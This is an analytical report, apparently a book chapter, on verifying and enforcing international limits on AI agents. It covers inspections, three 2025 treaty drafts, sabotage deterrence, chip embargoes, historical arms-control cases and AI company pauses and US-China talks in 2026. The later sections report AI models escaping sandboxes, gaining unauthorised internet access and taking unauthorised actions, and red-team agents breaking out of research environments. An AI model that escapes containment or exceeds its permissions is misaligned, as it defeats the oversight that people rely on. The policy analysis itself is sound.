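Inspections that reveal more about agency can also do more harm. A company's declarations would contain its model parameters and training methods, and a rival that stole them could build the same system. Sensors and taps could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. A register of data centres could serve as a list of military targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

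Baker and colleagues propose safeguards against theft. Both sides would agree on simple, open designs for the monitoring devices, scan the devices for additions and keep them off the internet. Inspectors could analyse sensitive data on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the inspecting side supplies and operates. The inspected side would control everything that leaves the room.

If each test reports only a pass or a fail, very little information can leak. A thousand such results contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, whereas even a compressed model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. A pass also wouldn't reveal how advanced a permitted system was, so it would give rivals less reason to race. But inspectors would have little information to help them interpret an ambiguous result. They could learn more by designing new tests as they went along, though this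 would also reveal more.

Open designs have a disadvantage too, because cheaters can study them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods and keeping others secret.

Chips that block forbidden work create a different danger, because whoever controls the approvals could shut down another country's AI systems in a dispute unrelated to the agreement. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this risk. Another option is to let inspectors see every approval but not refuse any.

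Inspections could also threaten ordinary users' privacy. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to thousands of chips partly to keep governments away from small computers and small projects. A rule against agents gives governments a reason to look below that limit, and searching for small conversions could mean reading private conversations or inspecting personal computers. A government could use the same powers against journalists or political opponents. Keeping the limit to protect these people would mean that some small agents go unnoticed.

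### Which rules inspectors could check

With enough access, inspectors could already check compliance with some hardware rules by counting the chips at declared sites and confirming that chips are switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power down their chips if inspectors can't otherwise be sure that the chips aren't doing forbidden work. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stay off. This gives countries a reason to cooperate with better monitoring, which would let them keep using their chips. Under the draft, supervised chips could run existing services such as ChatGPT.

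Inspectors could already partly check a ban on very large training runs. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and a project with 145,000 chips and hundreds of employees could be discovered in many ways. The main gaps are hidden chips and runs spread over many sites. Reliable technical checks need more work. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would take years of research before anyone could use them. The 2026 experiments are a start, but they covered single chips and simulations, not working clusters controlled by a determined government.

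Checking whether developers follow rules for training large models also requires research. Inspectors might one day confirm that a declared model was trained without forbidden rewards, or that a large provider's systems stop for human approval after a set number of steps. They would need secure chips or trusted clusters, and a testable definition of a forbidden agent. Even then, people might approve the systems' actions without reviewing them.

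Inspectors may never be able to verify that nobody anywhere has connected a capable model to a loop. They would have to check every copy of every suitable model, including published ones, and every computer that could run it. Scher and Thiergart mention that training AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement could reduce the number of inspections needed. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. For much more capable systems, they expect it to be extremely difficult and compare it to the alignment problem that the avoidance strategy was supposed to get around.

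## Treaty designs and their means of enforcement

Finding a violation helps only if somebody can then stop it. A treaty on advanced AI therefore has to specify what its members may do to a country that breaks the rules, and to one that never accepted them. Three proposals from 2025 differ on this.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which developers of large models would have to accept audits but would have to stop only if the auditors found an unacceptable risk. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony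 Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, combines caps on computation with strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | At least the United States and China | The United States, China and other makers of advanced chips |
| Forbidden outright | Training with over 10^24 operations, further training with over 10^23, and research towards superintelligence | Nothing | Training with over 10^27 operations, or running a system at over 10^20 operations a second |
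| What triggers a halt | Crossing a limit, or worrying results in monitored training | A government institute's finding of unacceptable risk | Crossing a limit, or a court order |
| What happens to a violator | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Its own government must pause the project | Its chips lose permission to run, and its executives may face personal liability |
| What happens to an outsider | No chips or chip-making machines, and force if it builds | It may miss out on trade and shared benefits | No advanced chips |

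### Limits on scale and limits on agency

None of these proposals simply bans agents. MIRI's researchers define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before a model is trained, so their proposal limits computation instead.

The draft's cap of 10^24 operations is about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The predictor in the earlier cost example would use 5 × 10^26, which is 500 times the cap. Members could build such a predictor only if the coalition granted an exemption, which the draft allows for medical technology and other work judged safe. A country that joined would therefore give up many of the benefits that the avoidance strategy was meant to keep.

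MIRI's draft would leave the easiest route to an agent open. Its limits on methods cover only those that change a model's parameters, so anyone could still make an agent by running an existing model in a loop. Its limits on training a model towards goals are stricter. In the earlier example, the conversion that used the least compute took 5 × 10^23 operations, five times the limit for further training. But anyone could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed the drafters assume, they would reach the limit in 73 days and finish the conversion in a year. A violator could do this unnoticed if the model fit in the chips' memory.

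Aguirre's proposal comes closest to restricting agency itself. He considers systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence the most dangerous. Anyone who built one would face strict liability, which means they would be responsible for the harm it did even if they weren't negligent, and they could share that liability with everyone else involved in making it. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. A passive system has very little ability to take actions or carry out complex tasks without people, even after modest modification.

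That last condition takes breakout into account. Scientist AI has no goals, but it might still fail the test because a short program could turn it into an agent. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He would allow systems with all three properties if regulators approved the developer's plans in advance and the developer could guarantee that the risk stayed below a set level. Only his caps on computation are absolute, and his training cap is 1,000 times higher than MIRI's.

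His way of counting computation would also restrict some agents. The cap applies to all the computation behind an output, including any earlier AI outputs that fed into it, back to the last significant change a person made. An agent that acts on its own results therefore uses up its allowance as it runs. If the example predictor became an agent and ran at the maximum permitted speed, it could continue for

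(10^27 − 5 × 10^26) / 10^20 = 5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 58 days, before a person had to step in. At a hundredth of that speed, the allowance would last 16 years. The rule would restrain an enormous swarm but hardly affect a modest agent, and, as with Osogami's limit on consecutive actions, the person might not look closely at what the agent was doing.

Under the conditional treaty, the amount of computation used to train a model determines only whether auditors examine it. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to government AI safety institutes. The proposals they reviewed would start regulating at levels from 10^21 operations, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10^25. Auditors could test whether a model can plan over the long term or spread copies of itself, so a large predictor might pass where an agent of the same size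 failed. This approach suits the avoidance strategy better than a low cap on all training does, but it depends on tests that the UK's institute says cannot yet certify a system as safe. Institutes may also get full access only to models built in their own countries, so a government that wanted its leading company to win would be judging that company's models.

### When a member breaks the rules

The conditional treaty makes each government responsible for pausing dangerous projects on its territory, and its recommended provisions include no penalty for a government that refuses. This arrangement may be enough to control companies, but it gives a state little reason to stop its own military project.

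Aguirre relies on denying violators the use of their chips. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote overseer, and their chips would stop working without it. In the compliance condition, this makes a violator's project more likely to fail, whereas sanctions increase the loss if it fails. He would begin with an American pause and a warning that the United States might lift it if other countries didn't follow. This offer suits a stag hunt, where each side will hold back if it expects the other to. The remote controls are the plan's weak point, because MIRI's researchers think owners could probably bypass them on current chips.

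MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed enforcement procedure. A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the accused country must open the site within 24 hours. The council can also demand that a violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

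These deadlines are long for AI, even though they are short by diplomatic standards. If turning a predictor into an agent took 1% of the computation used to train the predictor, a large data centre could do it in a day, so only continuous monitoring could detect the conversion in time.

A more serious weakness is that the council acts only by consensus, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The draft makes up for this by letting any member act alone on credible evidence. Except in emergencies, a member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or change a government.

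Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. They might break that promise after an actual attack, and countries outside the agreement would never have made it. The draft's precedents include Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None was an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. Between the United States and China, the agreement would ultimately depend on a threat that both might be afraid to carry out.

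A member that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. A government that was leaving in order to build agents would have little reason to cooperate, and it could use its remaining chips to finish long before the notice period ended. MIRI's researchers suggest several stronger precautions, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. They also considered having members destroy their chips, which could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but decided that this was not clearly worth the lost benefits.

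### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments can also threaten sabotage without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats could keep any country from trying to dominate the others through AI. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an attempt to build superintelligence threatens every rival, whether or not the builder keeps control. Rivals therefore have reason to disrupt the project, first by secretly degrading its training runs and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. A builder that expects this has little to gain by starting. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers are already in this position.

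Under this kind of deterrence, countries could keep building agents as long as none of them made a bid for dominance, since the same strategy calls for AI-enabled weapons and legal rules for AI agents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another report from MIRI, examines a similar arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage" and considers how agreements might make it more stable.

A threat deters only if the builder believes that the rival would carry it out. Let p be the probability that a suspected site really holds a forbidden project, a the probability that an attack would stop it, L what the rival would lose if the project went ahead, and K the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense if

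p × a × L > K

In the two-government game with a 10% chance of disaster, a government that refrains while its rival builds loses 120. Suppose an attack works 70% of the time:

| Suspected site | Chance that it is a forbidden project | Highest cost worth paying to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Huge new data centre, observed for months | 80% | 67 |
| Ordinary data centre, perhaps converting a predictor | 5% | 4 |

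A secret cyber operation that lost the attacker 10 would make sense against the huge data centre but not against the ordinary one. A missile strike that lost the attacker 150, because it might start a war, would not make sense against either. Even against the huge site, the strike would make sense only if L were at least 268, close to the 300 that each side loses when disaster is certain.

The example shows why deterrence needs visible projects. It also needs a clear threshold, since a builder can't avoid crossing a line it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the surveillance of rival projects and the definition of thresholds as "wicked" problems, which need continual adjustment and have no purely technical solution. Outsiders can see a nuclear test, but they may not notice when a model becomes more capable or more agentic. A rival might then strike too early, or wait until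 the builder had copied the finished model to other sites.

The obvious danger is escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to each step, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want data centres to be far from cities and open enough for rivals to see what happens inside. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, but this would also make it easier to order, which makes the threat more credible and may make an attack more likely.

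Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see one advantage of mutual deterrence over an arms race, which is that it slows both sides down. But they warn that developers may learn to protect their projects from secret sabotage. Governments could then threaten only ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. In the example, this removes the option that costs 10 and leaves the one that costs 150. Clear warnings and remote sites do little to solve this problem. An agreement to keep data centres open to inspection and easy to switch off might solve it, but would need the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

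### Binding outsiders through the chip supply

A coalition could put less dangerous pressure on most countries by restricting their access to AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print those processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the processors need. If the governments that oversee these companies agreed on a rule, they could block supplies to anyone who rejected it.

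MIRI's draft would use this leverage as both a penalty and a reward. Normally, members could buy AI chips from each other, but outsiders couldn't buy from them. Even a member would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chip-making machines. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing for much longer, so a country might otherwise join, build factories and then leave. The agreement could cover Taiwan despite its disputed status. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the draft suggests something similar for AI.

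An embargo works gradually. If a quarter of a country's chips fail each year and it can't replace them, a stock of 100,000 falls to about 24,000 after five years. If the country makes its own chips, the stock settles at

chips made per year / share that fails each year

At 20,000 new chips a year, the country's stock would come to 80,000. To maintain the 1,450 chips that could complete the 1% conversion in 100 days, it would need only about 360 new ones a year, which smugglers might be able to supply. An embargo could therefore prevent an outsider from training a leading model while having little effect on its ability to convert one.

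China's chip production also limits the coalition's leverage over it. In 2025 MIRI's researchers wrote that China had an emerging domestic supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips. Other countries could slow this industry by withholding chipmaking machines, but doing so would also give China more reason to become self-sufficient. The coalition would need China's consent, and its leverage would work mainly on countries that can't make advanced chips.

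### Who must be inside

How many countries must join depends on the size of the agents the agreement forbids. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. On these estimates, an agreement needs both countries and a way to enforce it elsewhere.

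A treaty covering agents that take tens of thousands of chips to train would also need to include the places that control the chip supply chain, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Countries that already have large stocks of chips would have to join or accept monitoring, since an embargo doesn't remove what they own. This small group could hold nearly everyone else to the treaty as long as training takes that many chips and outsiders can't make them.

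More countries must join the treaty as the number of chips a project requires falls. MIRI's researchers consider sites with 100,000 H100s easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. If training efficiency triples every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take only 100 in just over six years. By then the treaty would need every country with a modest data centre. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

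Which countries have to join a ban on all capable agents, including those made by adding a loop to a model, depends on where capable models are. If every such model stays on monitored servers, the countries that host those servers have to join, and providers have to watch for customers who build loops. If even one capable model is public, almost every government has to join and be able to enforce the ban at home, because people could build agents in any country whose government was unwilling or unable to stop them.

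An agreement between a few countries could therefore cover large agents for some years, but it could cover smaller ones only if its members also stopped publishing and leaking the models that people can turn into agents. Even then, it couldn't recall models that were already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had released many of them openly. MIRI's researchers accept that people will keep using these models, and they try only to prevent large modifications. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being run. That assumption becomes less safe the later an agreement starts.

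### What strict enforcement would cost

To enforce a ban on research, governments would have to keep track of researchers. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that major conferences draw about 70,000 people. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would have to punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it. The drafters suggest that countries could consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity.

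These measures would affect people who had done nothing dangerous. In the United States, they might also conflict with freedom of speech, since it is unsettled whether the government can treat even privately developed nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it. They would be least effective against a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers.

Enforcement would also concentrate power in two governments. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, anywhere in the coalition, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors unless it had an exemption. A hospital network in Brazil might have to wait for approval from two foreign governments before training a diagnostic model. The Executive Council could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations. This arrangement would make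 decisions faster but give smaller countries a reason to stay out.

A government could also misuse its right to attack, for example by claiming that a rival's military data centre was a superintelligence project. The council would review the attack only afterwards, and it couldn't censure the United States or China without that country's vote.

MIRI's researchers reply that continuing on the current path carries a much greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they write, perhaps one to ten people would command it. They think shared control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuses of the agreement. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or current methods can't produce it, governments would acquire these powers to prevent something that wasn't about to happen, and might not give them up.

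Aguirre's plan would intrude less. It would regulate only fairly large clusters, and overseers could receive measurements of chip use without seeing data or models. He concedes that within a country this would look much like nationalising computation, though he prefers it to a merger between governments and the companies that own the most powerful AI. The plan would also offer weaker protection, because developers could still build agents up to his cap with approval.

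A rule against every capable agent would require enforcement on personal computers. Even MIRI's researchers, whose draft is the strictest of the three, would not extend enforcement that far. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer devices and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft restricts research partly to prevent dangerous AI from becoming efficient enough to run on these devices.

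## How past and present restraint has held

No government has adopted any of these treaty drafts, so nobody has yet kept or broken a promise to forgo AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from restraint on other technologies, and from what AI companies and governments did in 2026. Four earlier cases differ in the things that decide whether restraint pays:

| | What a violator gains | How visible a violation is | Who could violate | Outcome |
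|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Little, for a nuclear power | Poorly visible, no inspectors | Dozens of states | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
| Nuclear weapons, since 1970 | A great deal of security and status | Fairly visible, with inspectors and scarce material | About 40 states by 2004 | Nine armed states |
| Gene-edited babies | Fame, perhaps a market later | Hidden until someone talks | Many fertility laboratories | One known violator |
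| Early genetic engineering, 1974–75 | A few months' lead | Fairly visible in a small field | A small number of laboratories | No known violation |
| AI agents | Profit, research and military power | Large projects visible, small ones hardly | A few companies, or anyone with a capable public model | No ban to test |

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and forbids members to develop, make or keep biological weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

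Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme at about the time they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Outsiders got a detailed account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

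The Soviet programme's long secrecy is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. If each of its 30,000 employees had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 95%. Since exposure took about 15 years, the real chance per person was probably lower. AI companies are much more open, because their engineers change employers and talk to journalists. But a state could run an agent project with Soviet levels of secrecy and far fewer people.

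Suspicion also played a part. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was also cheating. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no programme. Earlier inspections might have removed this suspicion, which is the main reason to defect in a stag hunt.

The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban even though it had little to gain, because it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 partly because it saw little military use for them. AI agents offer much more, in business as well as in war, so a ban on them without inspections would probably hold less well.

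### Scarce material and regular inspections

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined.

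Physical constraints have helped nuclear restraint hold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, so a violator has to process at least 3.5 tonnes of it, in a plant that is hard to build and hide. Inspectors can weigh and seal this material. By contrast, a thief can copy the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model onto a memory stick and leave the owner's original in place.

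Even so, inspectors missed a great deal. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they visited the sites Iraq had declared while it enriched uranium elsewhere. The IAEA obtained wider powers as a result. A state can also be much more likely to be caught than stopped. In North Korea, inspectors' samples in 1992 didn't match the plutonium the government had declared, but other countries failed to stop the project in the 14 years before the first test.

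Governments also reduced the incentive to build nuclear weapons. American promises to defend Japan and West Germany gave both less reason to build their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to members that agreed to forgo weapons. Advocates of Scientist AI similarly hope that providing AI's benefits safely will make a ban on agents easier to accept. The comparison is imperfect because companies can earn continuing revenue from agents' work, and nuclear weapons offer no such income.

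The nuclear record gives a rough idea of what success would look like. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. Four countries have built them since 1970: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. If 40 countries had been capable for all 56 years, the rate would be

4 / (40 × 56) ≈ 0.18% per country per year

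At that rate, the chance that at least one actor builds within 20 years is 16% with five actors and 97% with 100. The rate is only a guide, because the number of capable countries changed over time and some of the four never promised to refrain. But it suggests that restraint as effective as nuclear restraint might be tolerable for agents that only five actors can build, and would almost certainly fail for agents that 100 can build.

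### Restraint among scientists

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. An international summit had declared in 2015 that such births would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, and Chinese guidelines already forbade them. Several American scientists knew of his plans beforehand, but none made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

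The norm failed to stop He Jiankui, but it seems to have discouraged imitators. When Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature. He Jiankui wanted recognition, which his colleagues could deny him by condemning him. Their disapproval would have much less effect on a company whose customers pay for agents, or on a secret military project. The damage from his experiment was also limited to three children. A norm that one person breaks in several years works fairly well for gene editing, but it may be useless for a system that can spread beyond its builder's control.

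The fourth case is more encouraging. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the experiments could create dangerous microbes. Berg later wrote that all researchers observed the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference in California replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

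Berg's moratorium lasted only seven months, covered only specific experiments, and ended once there were rules for doing them safely. Few laboratories could do the work, and the first biotechnology companies had barely begun. The recent pauses at AI companies resemble the moratorium in length and purpose, but the competing companies have far more money at stake.

### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

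No agreement by AI companies or governments so far limits building agents. The companies that paused did so to make their agents safer, then resumed building them. Their conduct still shows how much the leading companies will give up alone and whether others follow.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles a player in a stag hunt who holds back only when the rival is no threat. Such a promise has no effect in a close race, when haste is most dangerous.

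Accidents led companies to pause training anyway. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links that decision to two of Anthropic's own incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

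Both pauses were unilateral, and each company gave its own failures as the reason. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have linked them. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop certain work, and the other developers would learn of the result and stop related work. They would all resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. In the weakest version, only public pressure would hold developers to this. The pauses of summer 2026 were not coordinated this way, so a rival that had no accident of its own could carry on.

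OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. After repairs, reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October.

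The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training. A rival that had paused in solidarity could therefore have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

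### Which steps rivals copied

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more deliberate slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it for alignment. He said this would not mean halting training. His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators get lasting access to each company, much like an employee's.
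- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

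OpenAI also promised to give evaluators access. This is a much smaller concession than stopping work, but the companies have not fully delivered it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in but says evaluators don't get the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Rival governments would object to inspectors for the same reason, and more strongly.

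The widest agreement came on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not make a defector more likely to be stopped or increase the penalty for defecting. It does include companies that had not announced a pause of their own, and a later law might build on it.

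On 30 November, Anthropic went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company also put off the start of pretraining for that model from November to January. Unlike the summer pause, which responded to an incident, this delay was a precaution. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

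Pretraining produces a predictor, so Anthropic's delay held back its next predictor while the company kept improving and selling agents. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier. OpenAI's pauses came closer to forgoing agents because they stopped reinforcement learning, but the company resumed it as soon as it judged its containment good enough.

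Under its new plan, Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, the company is therefore trying roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait he thinks everyone should observe. He may have other reasons for starting small, but the gap is what one would expect from a company that is held back by competition and would accept more restraint if its rivals had to accept it too.

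The pauses were also short compared with the leads they put at risk. OpenAI's 11-day pause used up 6% of the six-month lead over China that MIRI's researchers estimated, and a six-week pause would use up 23%. Companies have given up part of a lead for safety, but none has shown that it would let a rival overtake it.

No rival has clearly copied the latest delay either. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Altman said that OpenAI had already slowed its internal development and that this had hurt it competitively. On 1 December Gangwar was still asking whether anyone else would slow down, and Amodei argues that only a law could ensure wide compliance.

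Even the kind of law Amodei wants would not require anyone to forgo agents. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, verification and trust might change his mind. If he wouldn't, he isn't playing a stag hunt, and an agreement to forgo agents would have to overcome his belief that they are worth building.

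### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government welcomed the call for a slowdown. China's Foreign Ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* quoted the state-backed *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax". Before receiving Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence, his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

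Beijing's suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants both coordination with China and strict controls on chip exports to it, so China would have to slow down while remaining behind. A state far behind may then prefer to race, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Beijing would be more likely to accept a joint slowdown that didn't also lock in the order of the competitors.

The September summit produced a more modest result. Both governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to continue talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely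 reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell the other side.

Such a channel presupposes that both countries run agents. It could still keep a government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. But it depends on honest reports, and Soviet officials falsely blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. By late November the two countries had agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, and its scope remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

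Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This is broader than what President Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, which was human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the new understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

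The understanding would restrict how armed forces use agents but still let them build agents. It doesn't define a major action or provide for inspections. A military could let an agent plan an entire operation and have an officer approve it at the end. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, warned that without clear limits commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

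Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

Trump's statements are mixed. At the Shenzhen summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Afterwards, he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). He also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

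If a leader really believes both that the danger is a hoax and that the winner takes everything, the stag hunt gives little reason to expect restraint. Only a high chance of being stopped would deter a builder who sees no risk of disaster, and no inspectors are in place to make that likely. Trump's remarks about guardrails suggest that he takes some risks seriously, but the other side can't rely on them much.

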